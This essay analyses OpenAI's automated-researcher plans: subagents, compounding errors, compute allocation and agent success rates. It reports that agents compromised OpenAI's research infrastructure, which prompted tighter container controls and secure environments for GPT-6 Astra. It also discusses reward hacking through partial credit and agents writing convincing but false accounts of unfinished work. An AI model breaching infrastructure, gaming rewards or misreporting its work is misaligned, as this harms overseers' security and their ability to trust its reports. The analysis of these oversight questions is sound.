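Codex can hand parts of a job to subagents, extra agents it starts for particular tasks. Willison (2026) wrote about the feature on 16 March, four days before Heaven's article, and noted that many other coding agents supported the same pattern. According to the *Subagents* page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, the main agent starts the subagents, passes on follow-up instructions, waits for all the results and combines them into one answer.

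In May 2026 Codex divided a job among subagents only when the user asked. By default it could keep six agent threads open at once, and subagents could not start their own subagents. Users could raise both limits, but OpenAI warned that with deeper nesting, agents could repeatedly start more agents, which would raise costs and make results less predictable. A research lab in a data centre would presumably need many more agents in several layers, and would have to decide for itself when to divide a job. OpenAI has not disclosed how many agents it has in mind or how they would share what they find. More than two thirds of its own researchers already averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

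Besides saving time, dividing the work limits how much each agent has to read. A model reads everything in its current conversation each time it writes, and a long job fills that conversation with test logs and error messages. The concepts page of OpenAI's *Subagents* uses "context pollution" for useful information getting buried under this material, and "context rot" for the model's performance declining as less relevant details pile up. A subagent can read 10,000 lines of log and return a paragraph, which leaves the main agent's conversation free for requirements and decisions. But the main agent then relies on that summary, which may leave out an important line from the log.

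OpenAI recommends parallel agents for work that is mostly reading, and more caution when several agents edit code at once, because their changes can conflict. In the arithmetic project, three agents could safely investigate the three possible causes. But if two of them edited the same training script, one might undo the other's change, which would make the results of both experiments misleading.

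### Running the experiments

Codex can already write and run a training script. It also has an experimental feature for large batches of similar jobs. The user supplies a table, and Codex starts one worker for each row and returns the results in another table. OpenAI intends this for jobs such as reviewing many files, but a researcher could also use it to analyse the results of 50 small experiments. If a worker stops without reporting, Codex marks its row with an error. The default time limit for each worker was 30 minutes, while a research project might take days.

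Permissions are another obstacle to long unattended work. Subagents inherit the main agent's restrictions, such as limits on which files it may change. If an action needs new approval and the run has no way to request it, the action fails and the main agent receives the error. An experiment that needs more chips overnight would therefore have to wait for a person to approve them, unless someone had given the system broad permission beforehand. OpenAI has not said how much computing power an automated researcher could use without approval.

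Interpreting experimental results may be harder than producing them. Pachocki describes the study of deep learning as largely an experimental science. He says OpenAI's largest training runs are also experiments, and that their results sometimes surprise the company and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. An agent can easily report that a score fell by three points, but it may have to run several more experiments to find out why.

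### The check and the report

In one example from OpenAI, three agents review a proposed change to a program. One traces the code that the change affects, another looks for bugs, security problems and missing tests, and the third compares the code with the official documentation. All three have read-only access, so they cannot alter the work under review. Codex can also run automatic tests, which are often more dependable than another model's opinion.

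These checks can show that an experiment ran as planned, but they are much less useful for judging whether it supports the conclusion. Suppose the model's arithmetic recovers after an agent adds conversations full of prices and dates to the training data. Any extra training might have had the same effect. To rule that out, someone has to train a second copy of the model for just as long on ordinary conversations and compare the two. A reviewer that examines only the code won't notice that this comparison is missing. OpenAI has not disclosed how often its reviewing agents catch such mistakes, or how often they reject sound work.

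The report then goes back to the researcher. Codex already combines its subagents' findings into a single response, and reports can also end with a decision for a person to make. The Rundown AI cites an example from Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A report on weeks of research would be harder to use, because it would be based on summaries of summaries and no one could reread all the original work. It would need to include the failed experiments and let the researcher trace each claim to a result. OpenAI has not described what such a report would contain. In interviews for its November study, researchers still complained about "AI slop", a common term for low-quality machine output.

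### How OpenAI hopes to make agents work for longer

Pachocki has named several ways to let a system work alone for longer, and the simplest is a more capable model. A model that makes half as many mistakes per step can take roughly twice as many steps before it goes wrong, even without specific training for long tasks. In the April 2026 interview published by The Transcript Desk, Pachocki said he expected a strong improvement in general intelligence over the next couple of months. He was counting on this, along with access to OpenAI's infrastructure and more computing power while the model works, to produce the research intern.

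He repeated the forecast when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, telling reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* suggested that GPT-5.5 could become the base for a new generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o had been for o1, o3 and o4-mini. The article also noted a growing number of AI researchers consider language models a dead end and want new architectures.

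Training on written reasoning also helps because, on a long task, the model can record its results in the text and compare new ones with earlier ones. Without this record, it would have to work out intermediate results again or guess them.

OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning on very hard mathematics and coding problems, including some from contests. According to Heaven, these tasks force a model to keep track of very long texts and to split a problem into subtasks and manage them. A contest problem may state a condition in its second sentence that matters only after hundreds of lines of code. If the model has lost track of it by then, the program fails the tests and the attempt earns no reward. Over many attempts, training strengthens the habits that successful ones share, without OpenAI's staff having to spell them out as rules. These habits might include writing down the conditions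 first or testing one component before starting the next.

One of the leaders of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, made a similar case in a 2025 interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. The leader said that training a system directly for the desired outcome gives much better results than trying to "glue together models" not trained for the whole task. On this view, OpenAI should train the main agent and its helpers on the success of the finished project, so that they learn how to divide it. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trains the automated researcher this way.

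Training on long tasks takes a lot of computing, however. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a batch of 64 independent attempts has about a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of including at least one success, so more than half of such batches would contain no success to learn from. That is tolerable when an attempt takes a minute but not when it takes three days. A single score at the end of a three-day project also gives little information about which of several thousand actions helped. Developers can start with easier problems or give partial credit along the way, though a model may learn to collect the partial credit without finishing the job.

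The remaining route is to use more computing power while the model works. In the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki called this "in-context compute" and, as The Decoder reported, presented it as part of the theoretical basis for the research plan. A model can use the extra power to reason for longer, or to try a problem several times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts will include at least one success 83 per cent of the time, although the model or a separate check still has to identify which attempt succeeded.

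A model that works for longer also has to manage a growing record of what it has done. OpenAI found that two settings, neither of which requires retraining, improved both GPT-5.6's score and its efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. One setting lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other allows compaction, which replaces a long record with a shorter version. The results show that poor memory can explain part of what looks like a lack of ability, though research projects produce far longer and messier records than these puzzles do.

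### Why judgement is harder to train

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts with reliable scores, which explains Pachocki's observation that easily measured abilities improve fastest. In the arithmetic project, the choice of which cause to investigate first can't be scored quickly. A fair comparison would require carrying out all three investigations, and even then a sensible choice might turn out badly by chance.

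People often call this ability research taste. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines taste as a learned feel for the value of information. In the example, checking the scoring program might take one hour of computing time and have a 20 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If finding the fault would save 500 hours of unnecessary training, the one-hour check saves 100 hours on average. The arithmetic is easy, but estimating the 20 per cent takes an experienced researcher who has seen many models and many broken tests.

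Developers could use another model to score the choices, which is quick, but the agent would then learn to make choices that model scores highly. Experienced researchers could score them instead, but they are slow and often disagree. OpenAI could also hope that judgement improves as a side effect of training on mathematics and code. This may work to some extent, since someone who has solved many hard problems usually gets better at choosing an approach. It is less likely to teach a model which problems are worth solving, because contest organisers have already chosen the problems.

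The evidence that agents' research judgement lags behind people's is mixed. The researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised agents' judgement and said that the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, though, they said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, and one had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, describes an Anthropic measurement based on real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step was judged better than the human researcher's in 50 per cent of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60 per cent. Choosing the next step in a project that someone else has started is easier than choosing the project, but an automated researcher would have to choose next steps hundreds of times.

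### Downey's objection that errors accumulate

Even an agent with good judgement would make some mistakes over a long project. Doug Downey, the Allen Institute researcher whom Heaven interviewed, raised this objection to automated science, arguing that a system is less likely to get every task right when it has to chain them together.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), which Downey co-wrote, describes the tests his remark was probably based on. The institute, known as Ai2, had announced them in August 2025 (Ai2, *AstaBench*, 2025). The first version had more than 2,400 problems in 11 benchmarks, according to AIwire (2025). They covered understanding scientific literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and "end-to-end discovery".

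The end-to-end tests bear most directly on Downey's argument. Ai2 describes them as testing whether an agent can complete an entire scientific workflow without human help, from designing experiments to producing the research output. An agent might be good at searching the literature and writing code but still fail these tests, because it has to build on its own earlier results. The models Ai2 tested in 2025 are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do today, but the argument about chains does not depend on those scores.

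If each of a project's n steps succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the other steps turn out, the whole project succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right would therefore complete about 36 per cent of 20-step projects (0.95²⁰) and fewer than 1 per cent of 100-step projects.

Checking improves these odds a good deal. Suppose a check after each step catches 80 per cent of errors, never rejects correct work and allows one retry. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.95, and catching an error and retrying successfully adds 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.038. Each step then succeeds 98.8 per cent of the time, and a chain of 20 steps succeeds about 79 per cent of the time (0.988²⁰).

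OpenAI's description of its own research resembles Downey's chain. In September the company wrote that progress requires researchers to design an improvement, build the evaluations and infrastructure to test it, catch bugs during training and integrate the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

### Where the simple calculation fails

The steps in a real project are not independent. If an agent misreads the question, the project will fail even if every later step is flawless. An error spread this way in OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others the same day. Context rot can also make later steps less reliable than earlier ones, in which case estimates based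 on short tasks will overstate the success rate on long ones.

Other effects make long projects easier than the formula implies. Later steps can expose earlier mistakes, which the agent can then go back and fix. For example, a baseline score of 54 per cent instead of 61 can reveal a fault in the set-up. Projects also differ in difficulty. Suppose that steps succeed 99.5 per cent of the time in half of all projects and 90.5 per cent in the other half. The average is still 95 per cent, but the agent completes about 52 per cent of 20-step projects, mostly the easy ones, instead of 36 per cent.

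OpenAI's latest estimates fit this more forgiving picture. In October its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, EconoTimes reported. If a longer task were two shorter ones in a row, with independent outcomes, the second figure would be about 21 per cent. Agents may be recovering from some of their errors, or researchers may be giving them only the long tasks that suit them, and the estimates don't show which. Downey is still right that longer tasks fail more often.

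The calculation for retries is also optimistic, because an agent that failed through a misunderstanding is likely to repeat it. If retries worked only half the time, each step would succeed 97 per cent of the time and the chain of 20 about 54 per cent, rather than the 79 per cent calculated above.

Most of the benefit depends on the check, which could plausibly catch 80 per cent of errors in code with good tests. That rate is much less plausible for a claim such as "the model lost its arithmetic because the conversations contained too few numbers", because there is no known right answer for a program to compare it with. A reviewing agent can look for gaps in the argument, but if it runs on the same model as the agent that did the work, it may miss the same mistakes. If the check caught only 30 per cent of errors, the chain would succeed about 48 per cent of the time.

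Even the scoring of research tests can go wrong. Ai2 had to change the instructions for AstaBench's paper-search tasks in October 2025 because they did not fully match the scoring criteria. General-purpose agents then did better on one of the tasks, though the agents themselves had not improved.

Researchers can partly make up for not having a right answer to check against. They can write down what a theory predicts before running the experiment, or ask a second team to investigate without seeing the first team's conclusion. They can also repeat the experiment from different random starting points to see whether the effect persists. An automated system could do all of this, and keep at it longer than people would have the patience to. But doing five training runs uses about five times as much computing power as doing one, and the agents that propose and review the experiments need computing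 power too.

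## How OpenAI divides its computing power

OpenAI has four main uses for its computing power, and every extra training run takes chips that it could have used for something else. It runs finished models for ChatGPT users and business customers. It trains those models in large runs. It does research experiments, most of them far smaller, to find out what to put into the next large run. It also runs agents such as Codex for its own researchers, who made only modest use of them at the start of 2026.

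An automated researcher would need chips both for its own reasoning and for its experiments. An agent working overnight on a research question might start 20 small training runs, for example. Unless OpenAI acquires more chips, it would have to take them from customers, its next big model or other researchers.

These uses overlap, so any breakdown depends partly on how they are defined. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces each attempt at a task with the same kind of computation it uses to answer a customer. When an agent repairs a researcher's script, the work could count as inference in an engineer's breakdown and research in an accountant's.

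### Total and research compute

The fullest public breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending covers 2024. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, which relied on reports in The Information and The New York Times that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so these payments cover nearly all the computing power it used. The $1 billion probably understates research spending, because OpenAI spread that cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI elsewhere puts all research and development compute for 2024, including training, at around $5 billion. By that estimate, and counting the $1.8 billion for inference, OpenAI spent nearly three quarters of its computing budget on developing models and about a quarter on running them.

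Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments on how methods behave at larger scale, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and other development work. OpenAI was therefore already using far more computing power for research and development than for final training runs before its researchers handed much of their work to agents.

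OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 don't separate out computing power. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, OpenAI spent about $34 billion that year. Research and development took about $19 billion of that, and sales and marketing just under $6 billion. Research and development normally includes researchers' pay, so research compute must have cost less than $19 billion.

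OpenAI may also record some computing costs under other headings. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) lowered its estimate of sales and marketing spending after removing the cost of running models for free users. A company can reasonably treat a free chatbot as advertising. If OpenAI does so in its accounts, part of the $6 billion paid for computing power.

Epoch AI has also estimated that OpenAI's research, training and inference together used around 10 to 15 per cent of the AI computing power in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Epoch expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to keep growing faster than the world total during 2026. OpenAI confirmed in September that its available computing power had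 grown "significantly" since 2025, but gave no number.

Epoch AI began publishing more regular estimates on 9 September 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers research, training and inference at OpenAI and four other developers. The accompanying *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines a developer's computing power as what it uses, whether it owns or rents the chips. This is the right measure for OpenAI, which has rented most of its capacity. Epoch AI is an outside group, and its figures are modelled estimates rather than readings from OpenAI's data centres.

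### Who shares out the chips

Mark Chen allocates chips among OpenAI's research projects. According to the technology newsletter Sources, a reorganisation in March 2026 put Fidji Simo in charge of the company's products as chief executive of "AGI Deployment", which covers nearly everything outside Chen's research organisation and Greg Brockman's scaling organisation. If Chen's researchers and Simo's product teams wanted the same chips, Altman would presumably decide.

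Such disputes are likely because OpenAI can't end the shortage just by spending more. According to Mewayz's *OpenAIs Sora decision is all about AI compute*, local opposition, limits on energy and a lack of parts such as memory chips were slowing new data centres in the spring. OpenAI had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres and chips and was still short of computing power. Demand was also rising quickly. Usage of OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, had more than tripled in two and a half months.

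According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, OpenAI's researchers could follow the allocation of chips on an internal dashboard, and some were surprised by how much computing power the video generator Sora received, given its limited revenue and how little it added to the company's language models. Palazzolo and Efrati also reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that employees had complained that Sora was a drag on computing resources.

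### Where Sora's computing power went

Nobody has published the number of chips that Sora used, but *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. That was around 1 per cent of OpenAI's total spending, which averaged about $93 million a day in 2025. Sora's costs must have been higher than its loss, since it had some revenue, and video may have used a larger share of OpenAI's chips than of its money. But the comparison makes it unlikely that closing Sora greatly increased the computing power available for research.

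The best account of where the chips went also suggests that they didn't go to research. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that, before announcing the closure, OpenAI moved Sora's processing resources to running a new model code-named Spud, which powered coding and enterprise products. The chips probably weren't used for Spud's pretraining, since Sources reported that Altman told staff on the day of the announcement that it was already finished. They could have helped with later stages of training or with serving the model to customers, and the word "running" suggests serving.

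OpenAI's researchers also use its coding models, so some of this capacity may have reached them through Codex. The closure may also have saved the computing power needed to train a new model that the Sora team had proposed. Neither possibility is evidence that OpenAI moved a block of chips from video to the automated researcher.

### Agent use at list prices

OpenAI has been more open about its researchers' use of agents. It reports that use in dollars, as if each researcher were a customer paying for the company's API. The API charges by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one.

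OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at these prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The median had been only about $150 to $165 into July, according to Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart. The Rundown AI reported a median of $2,400 for October, from OpenAI's November study. Udinmwen gives $23,000 for "top researchers", which probably also refers to the 90th percentile.

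"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI's September figures leave out some agent use because its tools were changing too fast to keep complete records.

Median use quadrupled in about two months, doubling roughly once a month. Emberson found the same recent rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* by fitting growth curves whose slope could change partway through. Use at the 90th percentile grew by a factor of about 3.3, so the gap narrowed a little, but it was still almost ten times the median.

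At the October rate of $2,400 of agent work per working day, a researcher would use $600,000 worth in a year of 250 working days. This figure doesn't describe 2026 as a whole, because use was far lower for most of the year.

Multiplying the median by the number of researchers would understate OpenAI's total, because a few very heavy users raise the average well above the median. If half of researchers used at least $2,400 a day and a tenth used at least $23,000, the average was at least 0.4 × $2,400 + 0.1 × $23,000 = $3,260, even if everyone in the lower half used nothing. Over 250 days that comes to $815,000 per person. An organisation of 1,000 researchers would use at least $815 million of agent work a year at list prices, about 4 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

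Four more monthly doublings would raise that $815 million to about $13 billion. At that point, agents would compete seriously with training runs and experiments for chips, unless the cost of running agents fell just as quickly. Growth probably can't continue at the autumn's pace for long.

### Why the list price is not the cost

OpenAI priced the work at its published rates, as The Rundown AI pointed out in September, and those rates do not show what it pays to run the agents. Fortune described the $600 as "computing costs", and the headline of Udinmwen's article refers to "compute bills", both of which suggest that OpenAI pays these amounts.

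Besides the chips and electricity for a request, a list price has to help cover machines that stand idle at quiet times, the staff who run the service, the research behind the model and any profit. If running the agents cost OpenAI 40 per cent of the list price, for example, the usage priced at $600,000 a year would cost it $240,000.

The list price can still indicate OpenAI's cost when chips are scarce. If a customer would have paid full price for the capacity that a researcher's agent used, OpenAI lost a sale at that price. If the machines would otherwise have been idle, it lost little more than the cost of the electricity. OpenAI's overall cost depends on how often each case occurs.

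The dollar value can also rise without any increase in the amount of work. Suppose an agent uses 10 million tokens to debug a training script. At $10 per million tokens, the work is valued at $100. If the researcher switches to a model priced at $40 per million and the agent fixes the same bug with the same number of tokens, the value is $400. A chart of daily spending would show the same increase if the researcher had stayed with the first model and handed over four times as much work.

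The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Peter Steinberger, who created the agent program OpenClaw, had 100 agents working continuously on a large codebase for 30 days, at a cost of between $300,000 and $1.3 million depending on the speed setting. That is between $100 and about $433 per agent per day. The faster setting may well be worth the price, but the higher bill would not mean that the agents had done four times as much work.

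This effect may partly explain OpenAI's own jump during the summer. Willison guessed that the jump came when researchers got access to GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model could raise the total, probably both because it costs more per token and because researchers trust it with more work.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of agent running time each) for every human workday. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher. Running time thus rose by a factor of about 1.8, while the median dollar value quadrupled. The comparison is rough because it sets an average against a median, and agents may also have produced more text per hour. Still, it suggests that a good part of the increase in dollars came from something other than more running time.

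Token counts, unlike dollar figures, don't depend on prices. OpenAI found that the median member of its research staff used 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. Higher prices cannot explain this growth, which began well before the summer's jump in the dollar figures. But a high token count doesn't necessarily mean useful work, because an agent that keeps repeating itself also uses many tokens.

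Falling prices can skew the dollar figures in the other direction. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. If that rate applied to research work, a task worth $600 in mid-August would have been worth about $390 two months later. A researcher who moved routine jobs to cheaper models could therefore get more done while the dollar value of her agent use fell.

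### What researchers would give up for their agents

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people for its November study to find out what the agents are worth to their users. It asked what they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of the team's headcount or, as an alternative, reportedly 30 per cent of its computing power.

The answers are strong evidence that staff value the agents highly, but they don't establish that agents do 40 per cent of the work. People asked to give up part of a team would usually start with the colleagues whose work could most easily wait, and for three months they could postpone training new staff or starting a long project. Similarly, a team that runs ten experiments could cancel the three least promising, use about 30 per cent less computing power and lose much less than 30 per cent of what it would have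 learned.

The answers also depend heavily on what respondents imagined using instead of the agents. Going back to writing all the code by hand would be a far greater loss than using a slightly older model for three months. Respondents who rely on several agents every day might also have been thinking of the disruption of changing their routine, which would be worst in the first weeks.

The question was also hypothetical, so no respondent had to choose which colleagues would go or explain the decision to them. People can also give generous answers about a tool they like, especially if they work for the company that makes it. Economists generally put more trust in choices that have real consequences for the people making them. If OpenAI's managers began leaving vacancies unfilled and spending the money on agents, that would be better evidence than any survey.

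Still, respondents said they would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their chips. A plausible reason is that agents can do some of a colleague's work, such as writing and debugging code, but can't replace the chips that experiments run on. A team with good agents may even want more chips than before, because it can think of and set up more experiments.

### How chips moved in August 2026

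In the summer of 2026, new security rules forced OpenAI to reallocate some of its chips, and the company published part of the result. The data cover reinforcement learning and compare Astra-class models (GPT-6 Astra and models of similar capability) with all others.

OpenAI imposed the first restrictions on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the container service, which gives models separate computing environments during training, and later restored it with much tighter limits. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rearranged their work. The decline includes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Until 6 August, most of the Astra-class computing power in the data went to testing the new safety and security measures.

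On 7 August OpenAI added a requirement, for Astra alone, that researchers run the model in more secure environments. It had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattack abilities in OpenAI's safety policy. In the following week the allocation of GPUs to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the Astra decline.

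OpenAI gave only percentages, but they are enough to work out the relative sizes of the two groups. Call the Astra-class allocation before the new rules A and the allocation to all other models B. The increase in B equals 85 per cent of the decrease in A:

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A.

Other models therefore already had about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra-class models. For every 1,000 GPUs that had been working on Astra-class models, the week looked like this:

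| Models | GPUs before | GPUs a week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 1,000 | 408 | −592 |
| All others | 2,926 | 3,429 | +503 |
| Total | 3,926 | 3,837 | −89 |

The total fell by only about 2 per cent, while Astra's share dropped from roughly 25 per cent to 11 per cent. Rounding makes little difference, since a true offset anywhere between 80 and 90 per cent would mean the total fell by between 1.4 and 3.2 per cent.

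OpenAI concludes that when new controls take effect, computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise". It adds that researchers described finding other work for chips they could no longer use on Astra. This is to be expected in a company short of chips, because a team that has waited weeks for GPUs will take them as soon as another team has to stop.

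The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. Other models might have gained GPUs that week anyway, since teams were still recovering from the July shutdown. If 5 percentage points of the 17.2 per cent rise came from that recovery, chips displaced from Astra would explain the remaining 12.2 points, and the true offset would be about 60 per cent instead of 85. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would need to show data from several weeks before and after, or from comparable projects that the rules didn't affect.

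The data also cover only the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. They exclude pretraining and the chips that serve customers, so the 89 GPUs missing from the table may have been used elsewhere. The figures show which projects had the chips but don't measure how much the researchers learned with them.

That last point affects how much the rules slowed research. Before 7 August, OpenAI had chosen to put those GPUs on Astra, presumably because it thought they would be most useful there. If a GPU moved to another model was worth 60 per cent as much as before, the move and the small fall in the total would together have reduced the value of the research by about 7 per cent. This is considerably more than 2 per cent, but far less than the 59.2 per cent drop in Astra's allocation.

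A rule that covers a single model can still work if the danger comes from that model. Fewer experiments on Astra meant fewer chances for it to attack something, and the remaining experiments had to run in a more secure environment. The same rule does much less to slow AI research as a whole. Without breaking or evading any rule, researchers can develop a training method on a less capable model and apply it to Astra or its successor once the restrictions end.

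OpenAI argues that debates about the pace of AI should consider the best use of computing power freed by new controls. A company or regulator could, for instance, require that some of it go to safety research. Without such a requirement, the company would use it for whichever permitted project it valued most, which could be another attempt to speed up AI research.

The restrictions in July had a different result because they applied to a service that much of OpenAI's training depended on. Researchers could not avoid them by switching to another model, and computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Slowing the research as a whole would require limiting something that all the models need, such as shared training infrastructure or the total supply of chips.

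## What the agents do in OpenAI's research and how often they succeed

In its reports of 6 September and 18 November 2026, OpenAI sorted its agents' work by type and estimated how often they finished the tasks that researchers gave them. Unlike its figures on chips and spending, these figures show what OpenAI gets from the agents. Most of them come from the company's own records of how its staff use Codex. For the November report, it also interviewed researchers.

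### Six phases of AI research

For the September report, OpenAI classified the agents' work with a scheme that Epoch AI had recently published. The scheme divides AI research into six phases and was inspired by O*NET, a long-standing system for classifying jobs. The last column below illustrates each phase with the earlier example of a model that got worse at arithmetic.

| Phase | What it covers | In the arithmetic project |
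|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing to investigate the fault at all |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning a comparison with a second copy of the model |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the training script and collecting conversations |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving | Starting both training runs and watching for crashes |
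| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Working out whether the gap in scores is real |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing the report for the team |

OpenAI then sorted its coding agents' output, measured in tokens, into the categories of this scheme. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

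That last finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because decisions take few words. An instruction to stop one training run and start another fits in a sentence, while the code for the new run may take a thousand lines. Even if agents made every important decision at OpenAI, planning would be a small part of what they wrote. The company's statement that people still set priorities and choose which results to pursue is better evidence that humans still make the decisions.

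Counting output also understates some of the agents' work, because an agent that watches a training run may read a hundred thousand lines of logs overnight and write only three sentences about them.

### How much the agents run

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents together ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. The Rundown AI describes October's average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher as an elevenfold increase. That implies an earlier average of about half an agent-workday, which fits OpenAI's account of the months before June.

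The mid-August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours of running time per human workday. Agents can run all night, so one agent running nonstop could account for roughly that total. The October figure is almost 46 hours per human workday, or just under two agents running nonstop.

Most researchers use their agents in bursts. OpenAI's count of agents running at the daily peak includes subagents as well as the agents that a person starts directly. If a researcher gives one agent a job and it splits the work among three subagents, she counts as running four agents, even though she wrote one set of instructions and will read one answer.

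Running time can also mislead as a measure of progress, because a better agent may work faster. If a new model fixes a problem in one hour that took its predecessor three, the researcher gets the same result, but total running time falls by two hours. It rises only if she uses the time saved to give the agent more work.

OpenAI also reports that its researchers are contributing code faster. Its November report lists lines of code changed as an output of research, along with experiments and an index of model capability. But code is a research output only in a narrow sense, since an agent might replace a 40-line function with a 400-line version that does the same thing, and a good researcher might then spend a week finding out that the team needs neither. OpenAI acknowledged in September that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress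 is uncertain.

Other departments also took up agents quickly, though less quickly than research. OpenAI found that the median researcher's output of tokens grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. The average OpenAI lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85 per cent of their tokens in Codex. So part of the growth in research reflects a change across the whole company, and would probably have happened without a plan to automate AI research.

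### Fewer questions for colleagues

OpenAI's researchers now ask each other for help less often, which may be the most telling evidence about everyday use of the agents. The company counted the new questions posted each day, excluding replies, in one of the main internal channels where researchers seek technical support, and found a decline. As far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments also noticed attendance falling in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

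OpenAI links this to reports from staff that agents are very good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. The explanation makes sense, because when a training run fails at midnight with an obscure error, an agent can read the code, check the settings and try a fix before a colleague would have seen a request for help.

The researchers were trying to get their own work done, so their behaviour is more convincing than an answer to a survey. They would presumably go back to asking people if the agents kept giving bad advice. But OpenAI's tools may also have become more reliable during the year, which would have left fewer problems to ask about. The company could check this by counting errors in training runs over the same months.

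The time saved is also hard to estimate from the number of questions. Agents probably answer the common ones first, such as which version of a library to install. The questions that still reach an expert would then be harder on average, so halving the number of questions an expert gets would save less than half the expert's time on them.

### How OpenAI estimates success

Activity can rise without any useful result, so OpenAI also estimates how often its agents succeed. It uses what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI system that examines records of researchers' sessions with coding agents and judges how each task turned out. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which reads a text and assigns a label, it can take several steps, which might include looking for signs that the code later ran correctly.

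OpenAI groups the tasks by difficulty, using the estimated time a person would need as a proxy. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. For its September chart, it also left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which keeps a few heavy users from determining the result.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the success rate considerably. Suppose the classifier labels 100 sessions and marks 40 as successes, 40 as failures and 20 as uncertain. OpenAI would report a success rate of 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60. The uncertain cases are also unlikely to be random. A repaired script usually either works or doesn't, but a plausible explanation of an odd experimental result may go untested for months. The reported rates therefore probably describe engineering better than open-ended research.

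The classifier will also make mistakes about the cases it does judge. OpenAI gave no error rate for it in September and described measures of success as complex to develop and validate. If the error rate were steady, the estimates would still show an improvement but understate it. For example, if the classifier misjudged 10 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures, a true rise from 13 to 35 per cent would appear as a rise from about 20 to 38 per cent.

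An error rate that changes over time would be more serious. Newer agents may write more convincing accounts of work they did not finish, and a classifier that relied on those accounts would count more failures as successes each month. OpenAI could test for this by having experienced researchers judge random samples of sessions from March and October without seeing the classifier's results.

### The rise from March to October

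OpenAI's November estimates count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

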